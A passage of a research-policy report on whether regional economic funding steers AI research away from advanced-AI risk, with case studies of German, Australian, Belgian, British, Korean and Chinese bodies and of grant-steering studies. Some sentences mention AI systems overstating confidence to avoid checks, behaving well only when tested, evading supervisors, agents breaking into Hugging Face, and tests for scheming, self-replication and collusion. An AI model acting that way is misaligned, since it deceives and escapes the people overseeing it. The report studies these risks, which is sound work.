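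DFKI accordingly limits the centre's aim to guarantees and certificates "in specific use-cases". Some of its staff have wider interests. Kevin Baum, who heads CERTAIN, points out that people also trust institutions and organisations that no one can formally verify, and that AI is similar. He also notes that researchers do not yet understand well which desirable properties of a model are compatible. Both problems matter at least as much for advanced systems as for factory software.

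DFKI's *CERTAIN* (2025) describes what the centre planned to show at the Hannover Messe, a large industrial trade fair. It sorts its methods into four kinds of guarantee:

- by design, such as screening training data before a model learns from it
- by tools, such as systematically testing whether a generative model's outputs are acceptable
- by insight, such as pictures that explain how a model reached a decision
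- by interaction, such as letting a person change parameters and see new predictions

All four demonstrations would count as product assurance under the rule used for the DLR list. The tests of generative models come closest to advanced-AI risk research, because researchers could use the same procedure to check for instructions on making weapons as easily as for rude replies. That does not mean anyone at CERTAIN has done so. The centre works with the testing organisations VDE and TÜV, whose customers mostly want to sell a product.

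DFKI also used the fair to promote a "CERN for AI", a large shared European centre modelled on the physics laboratory near Geneva. A centre of that size could afford to study the most capable models. But DFKI presented the idea together with the need for European standards and certification, so the proposal does not show that DFKI planned research on loss of control.

CERTAIN's output is much harder to judge than its plans. Its website lists partners and staff but no publications, and a basic search of preprints for papers that acknowledge toCERTAIN finds none. This is weak evidence of inactivity, because DFKI employed many of these researchers before CERTAIN existed, and they may acknowledge other funders or none. Searching for "CERTAIN" doesn't help much either, since an unrelated EU project has the same name. CERTAIN is the strongest regional case, but the evidence is strong only for what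 its founders wanted.

### Four themes in Adelaide

The Responsible AI Research Centre opened on 9 December 2024, according to the University of Adelaide's *Responsible AI focus for new research centre* (2024). It belongs jointly to the university's Australian Institute for Machine Learning (AIML) and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The South Australian Government contributed A$5 million of the initial A$20 million in funding, and the university and CSIRO provided the rest.

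The Department of State Development's *Groundbreaking research centre launched to support safe adoption of AI tech* says the centre aims to "accelerate productivity and tech adoption". Ed Husic, then the federal industry minister, said AI and automation could add between A$170 billion and A$600 billion a year to the economy by 2030, so local businesses needed reliable research to use AI safely. Simon Lucey, the interim director, said some sectors had held back from AI because of safety worries. "Safeguards alone are not enough; we also need innovation," he added. Officials in Tulsa and the Rhineland had also treated safety partly as a way to speed up adoption.

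The research themes are broader than this suggests. The government announced four: tracing the sources of AI-generated content to prevent misinformation, safe AI in the physical world, AI that knows the limits of its knowledge, and AI that can explain its actions. None is about certifying a product, and the government spoke of building foundational models and better understanding how AI works. The state also pays only a quarter of the initial budget, so a minister who wanted more industrial work would have had to persuade two other funders.

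Two of the themes have since changed names. The third theme began as "Diverse AI", and Adelaide University's *Responsible AI Research Centre* now lists it as "AI system evaluation for safety". Its description now refers to safeguards and Australian workplaces, which moves it toward both safety and local use. The fourth theme began as "AI that can explain its actions" and is now "Causal AI for a changing world", but its description is still much the same, AI that understands cause and effect in complex, changing environments.

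The second name probably describes the research better. Javen Qinfeng Shi leads the theme and directs the whole centre, and the University of Adelaide's *Team* says he also founded AIML's Causal AI Group. The launch seems to have presented an established research programme in words that would appeal to the public. This is mild relabelling combined with selection, because the funders backed a group that was already strong in the subject.

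The third theme shows how close the two kinds of safety research can be. Suppose an AI assistant answers 100 maintenance questions at a mine and says each time that it is 90% sure. If about 90 of the answers are right, its confidence is accurate. If only 70 are right, it is overconfident, and the mine should have a person check more of them. But this test works only if the model reports its confidence honestly. Studying whether a model might overstate its confidence to avoid a check would be advanced-AI risk research.

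Qinghua Lu of CSIRO and the statistician Dino Sejdinovic lead this theme, which makes it the obvious place to look for work on language-model agents. No paper on agents is yet known to acknowledge the centre, but this is weak evidence that none exists. Instead of listing the centre's own papers, the University of Adelaide's *Publications* page links to the theme leaders' Google Scholar profiles, which mix the centre's work with all their other work, much of it from before 2024.

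The host institute's totals would be even more misleading, because AIML counted 302 academic publications in 2024 and the centre opened only that December. AIML also gained an industrial AI programme and another centre, funded with the Commonwealth Bank, that year. The three investments together came to more than A$40 million.

One paper, *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025), does name the centre as a funder. It studies whether a language model that only learns to predict the next piece of text also learns concepts that people can recognise. If a model has a recognisable internal representation of, say, "this is a test", someone inspecting its internals might be able to see when that representation is active, and so notice a model that behaves well only during tests. This kind of inspection will be much harder if the model's concepts are nothing like human ones.

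Under the strict rule, the paper fits neither category because it is not directly about deception or any product. But it draws on research into splitting a language model's internal activity into readable parts, which many people who study advanced-AI risk also use. It is a reasonable counterexample to the claim that economic-development money pays only for tests of current products.

The paper is much weaker evidence that the centre created such research. It appeared in March 2025, about three months after the launch and around when the centre expected to become fully operational, so the team had probably begun the work earlier. Five of the team's members, including Shi, thank the centre, while Dong Gong and Mingming Gong thank the Australian Research Council. The paper's title would also fit the work of a causal AI group, whoever funded it.

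### ARIAC and the race to build AI

ARIAC has no comparable list to count, but the researchers it funds usually cite grant number 2010235. Four papers that mention the project show the variety of work it allows. They are a convenience sample from a search that deliberately included counterexamples, so their proportions do not represent ARIAC as a whole.

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, tested how researchers judge explanations of a model's output. This counts as product assurance on a fairly generous reading, since engineers need to know whether they can believe such explanations. *User Preferences for Large Language Model versus Template-Based Explanations of Movie Recommendations* (2024) compares two ways of telling people why a system suggested a film. It concerns a specific application but focuses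 more on what users like than on whether the system works, so it belongs with the uncertain cases. Montero-Porras and colleagues (2024), in *Defaults*, report an experiment on how people govern common resources, which fits neither category.

Another part of ARIAC aims simply to make programmers more productive. According to UNamur's *ARIAC*, University of Namur researchers are developing AI that learns from a software project's history and helps people maintain the project.

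The fourth paper is the clearest counterexample in the four organisations' output. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) is about companies that rush to build powerful AI and neglect safety. It refers to "the existential risk that general AI poses to humanity", a subject far removed from weld inspection. One co-author, Tom Lenaerts, whom ULB lists as an ARIAC supervisor, uses game theory to study competition and cooperation.

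The underlying game comes from an earlier paper by Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, *To regulate or not* (2019). Developers race toward a large prize. Safety precautions reduce a developer's payoff at every step. A developer that skips them moves faster but may suffer a disaster that destroys what it has gained.

The later paper's example shows why this is a dilemma. The prize is 10,000 and the race is 100 steps long. Unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast but run a 50% risk of disaster. The small costs and rewards along the way can be ignored. Two safe developers finish together after 100 rounds and share the prize, so each earns 50 per round. Two unsafe developers finish after about 67 rounds and would each earn 75 per round, but the risk of disaster cuts that to 37.5. An unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize, worth 150 per round, or 75 after allowing for the risk.

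Each developer therefore does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, although both would prefer that both were safe. If the risk of disaster were much lower, say 10%, two unsafe developers would earn 67.5 each, which is more than they would earn if both were safe, so there would be no dilemma.

The 2020 paper added a network of 1,000 simulated developers, who had about four connections each on average and could copy neighbours who were doing well. When a few developers had very many connections, as large technology companies do, unsafe behaviour became less common in almost all settings. The researchers then forced some of the best-connected developers to always be safe. In long races, forcing only the most connected developer to be safe was enough to make everyone safe in most runs. This could happen even when the risk was low and faster development would have been better for all,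 so the measure can also stifle useful innovation.

These results come from a simple model, with no data from real companies, but they imply that a rule binding a few influential developers may achieve most of what a rule binding all developers would.

The acknowledgements list Wallonia's ARIAC grant and nine other sources of funding. Two of these are the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, American non-profits that exist largely to reduce catastrophic risks. Lenaerts alone thanks seven funders, including the Future of Life Institute, the Flemish government and the EU.

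The team first posted the paper in December 2020, and UNamur gives ARIAC's start as 1 January 2021. The version that thanks ARIAC also cites work from 2022, so the team probably added the acknowledgement during revision. The 2019 paper shows that the research programme was at least a year and a half old when Walloon money arrived, so ARIAC did not create it and at most helped to finish one part.

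The case is modest evidence against steering. Lenaerts took regional industrial money and kept working on AI races. The revised paper cites another study he co-authored, from 2022, on voluntary safety commitments by developers. The 2024 experiment on common resources, to which he contributed, is on a different subject, but it uses the same approach and is no more related to Walloon industry than the work on races was. An established professor with seven sources of income can easily accommodate one funder's preferences. That is harder for a doctoral student whose whole salary comes from ARIAC, and the four papers cannot show how many such students would have liked to study something else.

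### Shared funding, late papers and missing proposals

Mixed funding affects all of these comparisons. ARIAC has one clear paper on advanced-AI risk among the four if every funder gets full credit for every paper it supported, but only a tenth of one if that paper's ten funders share the credit equally. Neither method is obviously right, because an acknowledgement may represent three years of salary or a single trip to a conference. ARIAC supported three of the explainability paper's authors, one of whom also had money from a genomics project in Brussels, while a fourth worked under a Walloon project on logistics. The paper would count towards the totals for both ARIAC and the logistics project.

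Delay matters most for the newer centres. Adelaide's had been fully operational for less than two years by December 2026, and a careful study can easily take that long to plan, carry out and publish. ARIAC runs until September 2027, so some of its doctoral students have yet to finish. DLR's list stops in April 2026, three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If the incident led researchers in Ulm to work on monitoring agents instead of aircraft, the list would not include that work.

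Because of publication delays, papers that appear soon after an institute opens also often report work from the authors' previous jobs. This may explain some of DLR's physics papers and almost certainly explains the AI-race paper. Early publications are therefore poor evidence of what a funder caused, whether they support the hypothesis or count against it.

The most serious gap is the research that nobody proposed. Suppose two physicists join the Ulm site. One would be happy to work on anything. The other has read about deceptive language models and would like to study them, but sees that the institute's purpose is to bring transport products to market, and writes about monitoring aircraft instead. Their publications would look the same, so even a complete list of papers could not show that only the second physicist was steered.

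Earlier publications can help show whether the institute changed what its researchers studied or selected people already working on those topics. If most of the people behind DLR's 34 assurance entries were writing about automated vehicles and aircraft before 2021, the institute selected them. This is likely because, according to the founding announcement, DLR built the institute partly from its existing teams. For staff who came straight from a degree, better evidence would be the ideas they gave up before writing a proposal and the topics they chose after moving to another employer.

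## Statistical studies of how funding changes what researchers work on

Researchers who study how funding affects research topics have compared grant winners with unsuccessful applicants, or applicants with eligible people who did not apply. They use these comparisons because an institute's publication list doesn't show what its staff would have written with other funding. The studies below cover medicine, engineering and other fields, but not AI safety. They suggest that established scientists seldom change their subject much to get funding, so a centre for certifying industrial AI has probably attracted people who were already doing similar work. This inference is weaker for doctoral students and for researchers with no other source of funding.

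### The price of a change of topic

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets most applicants for its medical research funding propose their own topics. It also issues targeted calls, each of which sets aside money for a single competition on a subject the agency chooses. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to work on something different.

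He needed a measure of distance, so he compared the text of each call with each scientist's earlier publications. The algorithm, which the National Library of Medicine uses to find related articles, gives every topic in a document a weight:

weight of topic j in document x = λ(j, x) × √(1 / f(j))

Here f(j) is how common the topic is across all documents, and λ rises with the number of times document x mentions it. The similarity of two documents is the sum, over all topics, of each topic's weight in one times its weight in the other, so shared rare topics count for much more than shared common ones. If one document in 10,000 mentions Zika, one in four mentions cells, and λ is always 1, then for two documents that mention both, Zika adds 10,000 to their similarity and cells add 4.

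Myers then examined who applied, using data on 20.2 million pairs of a scientist and a call. On average, the scientist applied in 5.5 of every 10,000 pairs. He modelled the chance of applying as depending on similarity, the money on offer, the number of rivals the scientist expected, and other features of the call and the scientist.

Myers needed the expected number of rivals for each call, but the records show only how many people applied. Scientists may apply to a call for reasons missing from the data, in which case using the actual number of applicants would overstate how much money influences their decisions. Myers instead predicted each scientist's chance of applying from the call's features and the similarity of the scientist's research to it, then added up the predictions for all the other scientists. This method works only if a rival's similarity to a call affects a scientist solely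 through the rival's decision to apply.

In one version of the model, a one-standard-deviation increase in a scientist's similarity to a call raised the chance of applying by 17.5 in 10,000, which would take an average scientist from 5.5 to about 23 in 10,000. The same increase in money added 4.1 in 10,000. In the other versions that used this scale, similarity had between three and nine times the effect of money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that the scientists closest to a call responded far more than anyone else, with similarity in the top 1% having roughly 100 times the effect of similarity at the 80th percentile.

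Comparing the two effects, Myers estimates that a scientist would need a fourfold increase in expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation further from past work. That is a modest move. In his example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, the average next project and the projects one standard deviation closer and further away are all still in virology. They are, respectively, a dengue vaccine trial in the same species, a vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus, and a method for tracking genetic changes in viruses.

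The NIH paid extra for targeted research, but much less than this. First-year awards for targeted grants were about 9% larger than those for open grants in the same area and period, and about 22% larger when Myers compared grants to the same scientist. Premiums of that size would not persuade many scientists to change direction. Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, accordingly summarise his finding as a selection effect, in which the scientists who applied had already worked on the topics in the call. A funder may be happy with that, because Myers found that targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, whose output may be worth more than the premium.

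The fourfold figure may reflect more than distance. NIH staff told Myers they used targeted calls to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio, and members of Congress also ask for research on particular subjects. If scientists had avoided some of these topics because they thought them unpromising, part of the figure would be compensation for working on topics they disliked.

### Winners, losers and the years after a grant

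Mancuso and Broström studied what applicants publish after a targeted funding call, using 21 calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research ran between 2011 and 2018. Their data included successful and unsuccessful applicants, as well as comparable scientists who could have applied but did not. They measured how similar each person's publications were to the text of the call, both before and after it.

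Applicants moved toward the topic more than non-applicants did. Surprisingly, any difference in how fast winners and rejected applicants moved was too small to detect. If grants steered research only by funding the winners, rejected applicants should have stayed with their earlier topics, but they also moved toward the new one.

One explanation is that writing an application gives people ideas and collaborators, and those who lose may find other money or do a smaller version of the project. A call would then steer everyone who applies, including people the funder never pays. The other explanation is that applicants were already heading toward the topic and applied for that reason. Matching people on their past publications does not easily rule this out, because a scientist's plans appear in print only years later. In AI safety, the first explanation would mean that a group that studies deceptive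 models, redesigns its project for a regional call and loses might still go on to study insurance claims, while the second would mean that the call had changed nothing.

British evidence gives more support to the idea that funders can steer research. In *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, Madsen and Nielsen (2024) studied 10,475 grant winners in physics, engineering and bioscience. They matched people whose grants had aims set by the funder with similar people who had proposed their own aims. Those with funder-set aims changed their research focus more. This is compatible with the Swedish result, since Madsen and Nielsen compared winners only with other winners. If applying for a targeted grant shifts someone's research, winners of targeted grants will shift more than winners of open ones, even though unsuccessful applicants for targeted grants shift too.

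Both British groups tended to return to their original interests when the money ran out. According to Mancuso and Broström, Myers found something similar at the NIH, where winners' papers were close to the topic of the call at first and less so after a few years. A single grant therefore seems to change what a scientist works on only temporarily. But someone who goes from one three-year certification grant to the next may never go back, so renewal could make the change permanent.

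The return to old topics can also be used to test whether a programme that has ended changed what its researchers worked on. Confiance.ai finished in 2024. If it steered its academic researchers toward new topics, their papers should by now be drifting back toward what they wrote about before 2021. If it selected people who already worked on robustness and explanation, there should be no drift. The comparison would have to exclude researchers who moved on to its successor.

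In a larger study now under way, *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, Brady, Traag and colleagues compare 100 targeted programmes, with more than 10,000 grants, to 70 non-targeted ones with more than 80,000. In 2025 they reported a "close alignment" between targeted funding and what scientists publish. That finding fits equally well whether funding changed researchers' topics or went to researchers already working on them. Their method should better distinguish the two, because it measures how each grant holder's topics changed and subtracts the change that happens without targeting.

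### Larger and longer grants

Regional programmes often run for three or four years, which seems short for risky research. The survey experiment by Myers and Tham gives limited support to the idea that longer grants would free researchers to study more distant dangers.

Between October 2022 and March 2023 they emailed about 132,000 American professors, and 4,175 gave usable answers. Each professor imagined a randomly drawn grant of between $100,000 and $2 million, lasting two to ten years, and chose the two most important changes it would allow from a list of five:

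| Change | Share of professors choosing it |
|---|---|
| Increase the size of ongoing projects | 61% |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% |
| Increase speed | 36% |
| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33% |
| Increase accuracy or reliability | 17% |

Even when offered hypothetical funding for any project, only a third of the professors ranked changing direction among their top two choices. Larger grants made them more likely to expand their existing work and less likely to try something new. Longer grants made professors care less about speed, but only those with tenure became more willing to take risks.

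That last result matters for centres that employ most of their staff on temporary contracts, because a longer grant may do little for a postdoctoral researcher who must find another job when it ends. The professors did not value extra time very highly, and on average would give up only about $50,000 of a grant to extend it by a year.

Myers and Tham found that realistic changes to grants move the chance of choosing a given strategy by one or two percentage points. If this effect grew in proportion, doubling a grant from three years to six would move that chance by about seven points. A centre's director would notice a change of that size, but it would not transform the centre.

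Only 3.3% of the professors Myers and Tham emailed completed the survey. Respondents had similar grants and publications to those who did not respond, and Myers and Tham used random variation in the rewards and reminders to correct for differences they could not observe. A more basic limitation is that respondents were predicting their own behaviour, and it is easy to choose "riskier projects" in a survey because nobody will ask for results.

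### A centre with short grants and required partners

Suppose a region has 200 AI researchers, of whom 40 already work on inspection or testing, five study risks from advanced AI, and 155 work on other topics. The region issues a call for certification tools. If 20% of the first group and 1% of everyone else apply, the region can expect eight applicants from the 40 and one or two from the remaining 160. The five who study risks from advanced AI would produce an average of one applicant in every 20 such calls. Hardly anyone would have changed topics, but all the funded projects would be product assurance, so someone who looked only at those projects might think the call had transformed local research.

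These numbers are invented, but high switching costs would produce this pattern, provided the five had other money. Scientists in the NIH study could always enter the agency's large open competitions, and Myers's model treats the value of that alternative as fixed. Someone whose contract is about to end may have no alternative but to leave research. If half of the five were in that situation and applied for the certification money, the region could lose half of its work on advanced AI through a call that was no more generous than before.

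A regional funder can also quadruple a researcher's expected funding without offering larger grants. Expected funding is the size of the grant times the chance of winning it. A researcher with a 10% chance of winning €1 million in a national competition has expected funding of €100,000. If a regional call admits only a few local institutions and gives the same researcher a 40% chance of the same sum, expected funding rises to €400,000. By Myers's estimate, that is enough to shift a researcher's topic by one standard deviation. Restricting who may apply could therefore change what eligible researchers work on, as well as excluding everyone else.

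The evidence on grants that require an industrial partner is disputed. Mancuso and Broström cite Banal-Estañol and colleagues (2015) and Goduscheit (2022) for the criticism that these grants push academics into less productive and less novel work. But they call the evidence "far from conclusive", citing Callaert and colleagues (2015). Novelty also doesn't measure which topics researchers work on. A method for monitoring a bank's AI agents, developed with an industrial partner, could be highly original, while a paper on chatbot deception written without one could be routine.

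More specifically, partners could make some topics easier to switch to. Myers notes that a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, so new tools are part of the cost of changing topics. In applied AI, the scarce input is often data, so a partner that supplies weld photographs makes it much easier for a researcher to move into weld inspection. A researcher who wants to study deceptive models gets no such help unless the partner runs language-model agents. The partner requirement may therefore make only some changes of topic easier. Companies can also influence the subject before any partnership exists because, as Mancuso and Broström point out, many targeted schemes base their topics partly on industry's preferences.

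### Are doctoral students easier to direct?

New doctoral students have no laboratory to re-equip and no reputation in another field to give up. If those obstacles keep established scientists on their old topics, students should be the easiest to redirect. Mancuso and Broström mention a related worry that students paid entirely from a supervisor's grant may be locked into projects that someone else has defined too narrowly.

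The evidence on junior researchers does not fit this expectation well. In the Swedish study, winners showed no extra shift, which was especially striking among juniors. In one of Myers's NIH samples, new investigators made up 26% of the open applications but only 20% of the targeted ones. *Off the beaten path*, a study of why academics enter new fields, finds that each step up the academic hierarchy makes them more likely to do so. It finds no link between having research funding and entering a new field, but it does find tentative signs that academics with a grant go further when they enter one.

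But most of these junior researchers already have a doctorate and a specialism in which they still need to build a reputation, so they may have more to lose from changing topic than either a professor or a first-year student. It remains plausible that students are easy to steer, but these studies do not test this, because first-year students usually have no earlier papers to compare with those they publish after a grant.

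One could test this within a single laboratory where some students are on project grants and others are on general scholarships. If the students on project grants wrote more about product assurance despite having the same supervisor and equipment, the funding would be a likely cause. The comparison would be stronger if chance or timing had decided who got which kind of funding, since students who want to study something unusual may seek out scholarships.

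The programme probably diverted few people. If one in 20 of ARIAC's 50 doctoral students would otherwise have studied advanced-AI risk, it diverted two or three, though that might still matter in a small field. The British grant holders went back to their original interests when the money ran out, but a doctoral student's funded topic is their original interest, and they will find it hard to switch later.

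### From biomedicine to AI safety

The fourfold estimate comes from laboratory science, and the NIH applications that Myers used to compare productivity date from around 2004. A researcher who tests the robustness of image models can use much of the same mathematics and many of the same computers to study a chatbot's safeguards. Switching between product assurance and advanced-AI risk may therefore be easier than switching between two areas of biology. That would help funders steer researchers to new topics, but it would also make it easier for researchers to return to their old ones. Work that needs the most capable models is an exception, because access to them can be harder to get than laboratory equipment.

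Myers's measure of distance would also work poorly here, because it gives weight to rare terms that papers share. A paper on attacks that fool traffic-sign recognition and a paper on attacks that make a chatbot help with hacking may share many rare technical terms. The algorithm would probably score them as similar, and a researcher who moved from the second subject to the first would seem not to have changed subject. A study of AI safety would need people, or a carefully checked model, to classify the papers instead.

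The NIH's targeted calls often had the opposite purpose from a regional innovation call. Thomas Insel, then director of the National Institute of Mental Health, said his institute used them partly for "high-risk science that may suffer in peer review". Regional funders mostly want applied work, which companies may also fund and which can lead to industry jobs. Some researchers would welcome a move to applied work, so getting them to switch could cost much less than Myers estimated. His estimate might be a better guide to the cost of bringing product engineers into research on advanced AI.

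Many AI researchers who took up language models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 would have done so whoever funded them. A study of AI grants would therefore need to compare grant recipients with rejected applicants, as in Sweden. But the Rhineland call's €10 million would pay for only about ten projects at €1 million each, too few for reliable statistics. For a convincing study, researchers would have to combine many regional programmes and persuade each funder to share the names of its rejected applicants.

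## Comparison with safety bodies funded for other reasons

Regional AI programmes are too small for the statistical methods that economists use to study medical grants, but researchers can still compare their agendas with those of bodies that governments fund for security. If economic aims push research toward product assurance, the security bodies should do more research on risks from advanced AI than the regional programmes do, even when both are in the same country and have similar staff.

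The German and British institutes fit this expectation, but South Korea, Beijing and Shanghai do not, because governments there want growth from AI and still support work on the risks of advanced models. The mandate a funder writes seems to matter more than whether the funder hopes for growth. However, there are only about a dozen cases, and other explanations fit many of them.

### Germany's new institute

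On 8 June 2026 Germany's National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, decided to set up a national AI Safety and Security Institute. According to Wählisch's *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (2026), the issue gained attention during a public debate over whether attackers could use Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, against the country's financial system. A week later, reporters asked Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt about the US government's move to block access to Anthropic models that are good at finding software vulnerabilities. He said that countries that do not help shape the technology could soon be "among the victims" (dpa, *Minister*, 2026).

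By contrast, the senate of DLR, a research organisation, created the DLR institute in 2020. The institute's stated aim is to help bring AI products to market, mainly in transport.

The remit of Germany's new institute seems to have grown within three months. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, read the council's decision as referring mainly to cybersecurity. But *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (Fame Systems, 2026) reports that when the institute began work in Berlin on 31 August, the digital ministry pointed to recent publications on AI safety incidents and to increasingly concrete risks from loss of control. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, between the decision and the launch. If that incident helped to widen the remit, the agenda changed without a change in the funder's purpose.

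Outside experts have proposed that the institute also cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The government has not fully defined the institute's long-term scope, so these proposals are not evidence of what it will study.

There is also no published budget. Most proposals range from €60 million to €75 million a year, close to the £66 million that Britain's institute receives. In October 2026 the government still had no concrete long-term plans for the institute's organisation, staff or finances, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026), a summary of the government's answer to a parliamentary question. By contrast, the DLR institute opened with plans for up to 120 staff. Regardless of its ministers' stated priorities, Germany currently has firmer plans for research on AI in transport than for research on losing control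 of AI.

The institute may also struggle to get access to the models it is meant to assess. It is not a regulator, so it depends on developers' goodwill, but the two agencies at its core have enforcement powers. Pralle and colleagues describe a developer that voluntarily tells the institute about a weakness in an unreleased model. The Federal Network Agency, which helps run the institute and enforces the AI Act in Germany, could use that information to ask the European Commission to act against the developer. Developers who foresee this will share less. Pralle and colleagues suggest giving the two agencies only general findings that do not concern any particular company.

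Pay is another obstacle. A German rule generally prevents bodies that depend on federal funding from paying staff more than comparable federal employees, and specialists in advanced AI can earn far more in industry. If the institute cannot hire them, it will have to rely on staff from its two host agencies, whose main experience is in computer security and regulating networks. Its agenda could then shift toward those subjects, much as the DLR institute publishes physics because it employs physicists.

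### The same organisations in both kinds of work

The Federal Office for Information Security allows a closer comparison because it has done both kinds of work. In 2019 it agreed to help Fraunhofer IAIS write the catalogue for testing AI applications, a project with an economic aim. In 2026 it became one of the two agencies at the core of the national institute. According to Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026), the office handles cybersecurity and the Federal Network Agency covers safety more broadly.

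The office's work therefore changed when another part of government, with a different purpose, gave it a new task, as the hypothesis predicts. But the two assignments were seven years apart, and in 2019 no language model could break into a company's servers. By 2026 a cybersecurity agency would probably have been studying such models regardless of who assigned the work.

DFKI, the research centre that hosts CERTAIN in Saarland, also has interests in both fields. Its chief executive, Antonio Krüger, contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review of risks from general-purpose AI. In DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published*, he calls for a German institute to monitor AI's development and risks and continuously advise the federal government. DFKI's leaders evidently knew about advanced-AI risk, so ignorance does not explain why CERTAIN's plans concentrate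 on guarantees for specific uses. DFKI may have thought that different funders should pay for different kinds of work.

German business also wanted the institute. Bitkom, the country's digital industry association, argues for it in its position paper *AI Security Institute* (2026). Fame Systems reports that Bitkom wants funding of at least €100 million for the first two years and €75 million a year after that. OpenAI also lobbied for an institute, according to its entry in the parliament's lobbying register, *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026). Companies' economic interests therefore do not always favour product assurance. A bank that buys a language model, for example, may want the state to check the model for dangers that the bank could not find itself.

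These requests came with limits. Industry associations wanted the institute to leave labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics alone, arguing that other bodies already deal with them competently. The institute would assess OpenAI's models, among others, so OpenAI has good reason to prefer a scientific partner to a regulator. Business support for research on advanced AI may depend partly on whom the findings would burden.

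### The contest to host it

Several German regions tried to attract the institute. Bavaria campaigned for Munich, and individual members of the federal parliament favoured Dresden or Darmstadt. Saarland made the most explicitly regional bid, presenting the institute as part of its transition from old industries to technology. Anke Rehlinger, the state's minister-president, offered financial help, possibly including rent for a time. Several local research institutions signed a letter of support.

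Saarland, where the ERDF pays for CERTAIN, also offered money toward an institute for studying the most capable models. A government that cared only about certifying products for local companies would have had little reason to make that offer. It fits the theory that regions want jobs and investment and care less about the research topic. The federal government would have paid for most of the research and written the mandate, so Saarland could have gained the jobs without valuing the results.

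The federal government chose Berlin for the institute's first phase, reportedly to keep it close to the ministries it advises. The local business-promotion agency still welcomed it as an addition to the city's "tech scene". The location for the second phase appears to be undecided, and Saarland's economics minister has said the state will try again.

Moving the institute from Berlin to Saarbrücken with state money would provide an unusually good test of whether regional funding steers research. Researchers could compare the institute's agenda before and after the money arrived to see whether it shifted toward certification. They would need to track relocated staff and new local recruits separately, because a change of staff could produce the same shift.

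### Britain's institute and its grants

Britain founded its institute in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit. It is part of the government's science and technology department, can pay more than the rest of the civil service and has priority access to computing power. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* reports that the institute has tested leading models, including Anthropic's Mythos series, for security risks before their release. No regional centre discussed earlier is known to have had comparable access.

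The research agenda the institute published in 2025 is close to what the hypothesis would predict for a body with a security purpose. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, crime, AI systems that act autonomously and AI's influence on people. It also covers safeguards, alignment and the control of models that may try to get around their supervisors, a problem Certified AI's test catalogue leaves out.

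In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a grant programme with an initial £15 million from public, private and charitable partners. It offered up to £1 million per project to researchers in any country. The hypothetical Aachen study of deceptive language models, which could not have met the Rhineland call's technology readiness level, would have suited this programme well. The Aachen group would have had to trim its €1.5 million budget, but would not have needed to find a local company or build a prototype.

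The British government has justified its AI institute on grounds of economic growth as well as security. When it changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, the headline of its announcement promised to "unleash growth". Officials presented protection from AI's dangers as a condition for using AI widely, much as officials did in Tulsa and Adelaide. The institute still kept alignment and control on its agenda. Growth language in a press release is therefore poor evidence of what a body studies, especially if its budget and targets do not depend on growth.

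The same department also funds product assurance. In September 2025 it published a plan to develop Britain's market in independent AI assurance, which it presented as a growing industry. The plan included an £11 million innovation fund. The department and year are the same as for the Alignment Project, but the purpose and topics differ. This comparison supports the view that economic aims affect what a funder asks for. It doesn't show that any researcher changed subject, because the department could have given each fund's money to people already doing that work.

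### South Korea's two aims

South Korea's government founded its AI safety institute, Korea AISI, in November 2024 within ETRI, a large public research institute for electronics and telecommunications. Korea AISI says it evaluates the risks of AI models and develops ways to reduce them. It also promises to help Korean AI companies "enhance their competitiveness and expand globally". Most of the other bodies keep these aims separate. Because of the second aim, Korea AISI's funding is at least partly economic-development funding.

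Korea AISI's research programme has two halves. The first covers bias, explainability, cybersecurity and the detection of deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound). Much of this could count as product assurance, depending on the system studied. The second covers future risks. The institute's *AI Safety Research* lists alignment, protective mechanisms for future AI and long-term risks from general-purpose models. The phrase "loss of control" does not appear in its descriptions, but alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act in line with human values, addresses much of the same problem.

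This is evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis, that any economic aim keeps advanced-AI risk off the agenda. It is weaker evidence about the research itself, because a list of topics does not show how many people work on each. The institute could assign 90% of its staff to deepfakes and explainability and still describe its programme accurately.

Two features of the Korean case may explain the difference from Saarland or the Rhineland. South Korea has companies that build large language models, so research on general-purpose AI can help local firms directly. The institute also represents the country to similar institutes abroad. Six months before its launch, South Korea co-hosted an international AI safety summit in Seoul, where governments promised to support safety institutes and links between them. A Korean institute that studied only factory cameras would have had little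 to discuss with its British counterpart. A national government may value such cooperation, but a regional development agency usually gains nothing from it.

### City money in Beijing and Shanghai

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory is the strongest counterexample. It opened in 2020 with backing from a city government that wanted to build a local AI industry. Most of its work is on developing AI, including a family of language models called Intern. But in July 2025 it and Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that specialises in AI safety, published a framework they had co-written for managing the risks of frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

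In a technical report published the same month, the laboratory applied the framework to recent models. It tested for seven dangers:

- cyberattacks
- help with biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that people do not control
- strategic deception and scheming
- self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers
- collusion between AI systems

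The framework has two thresholds for each danger. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a risk that nobody should accept. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and one between the two lines is in the yellow zone.

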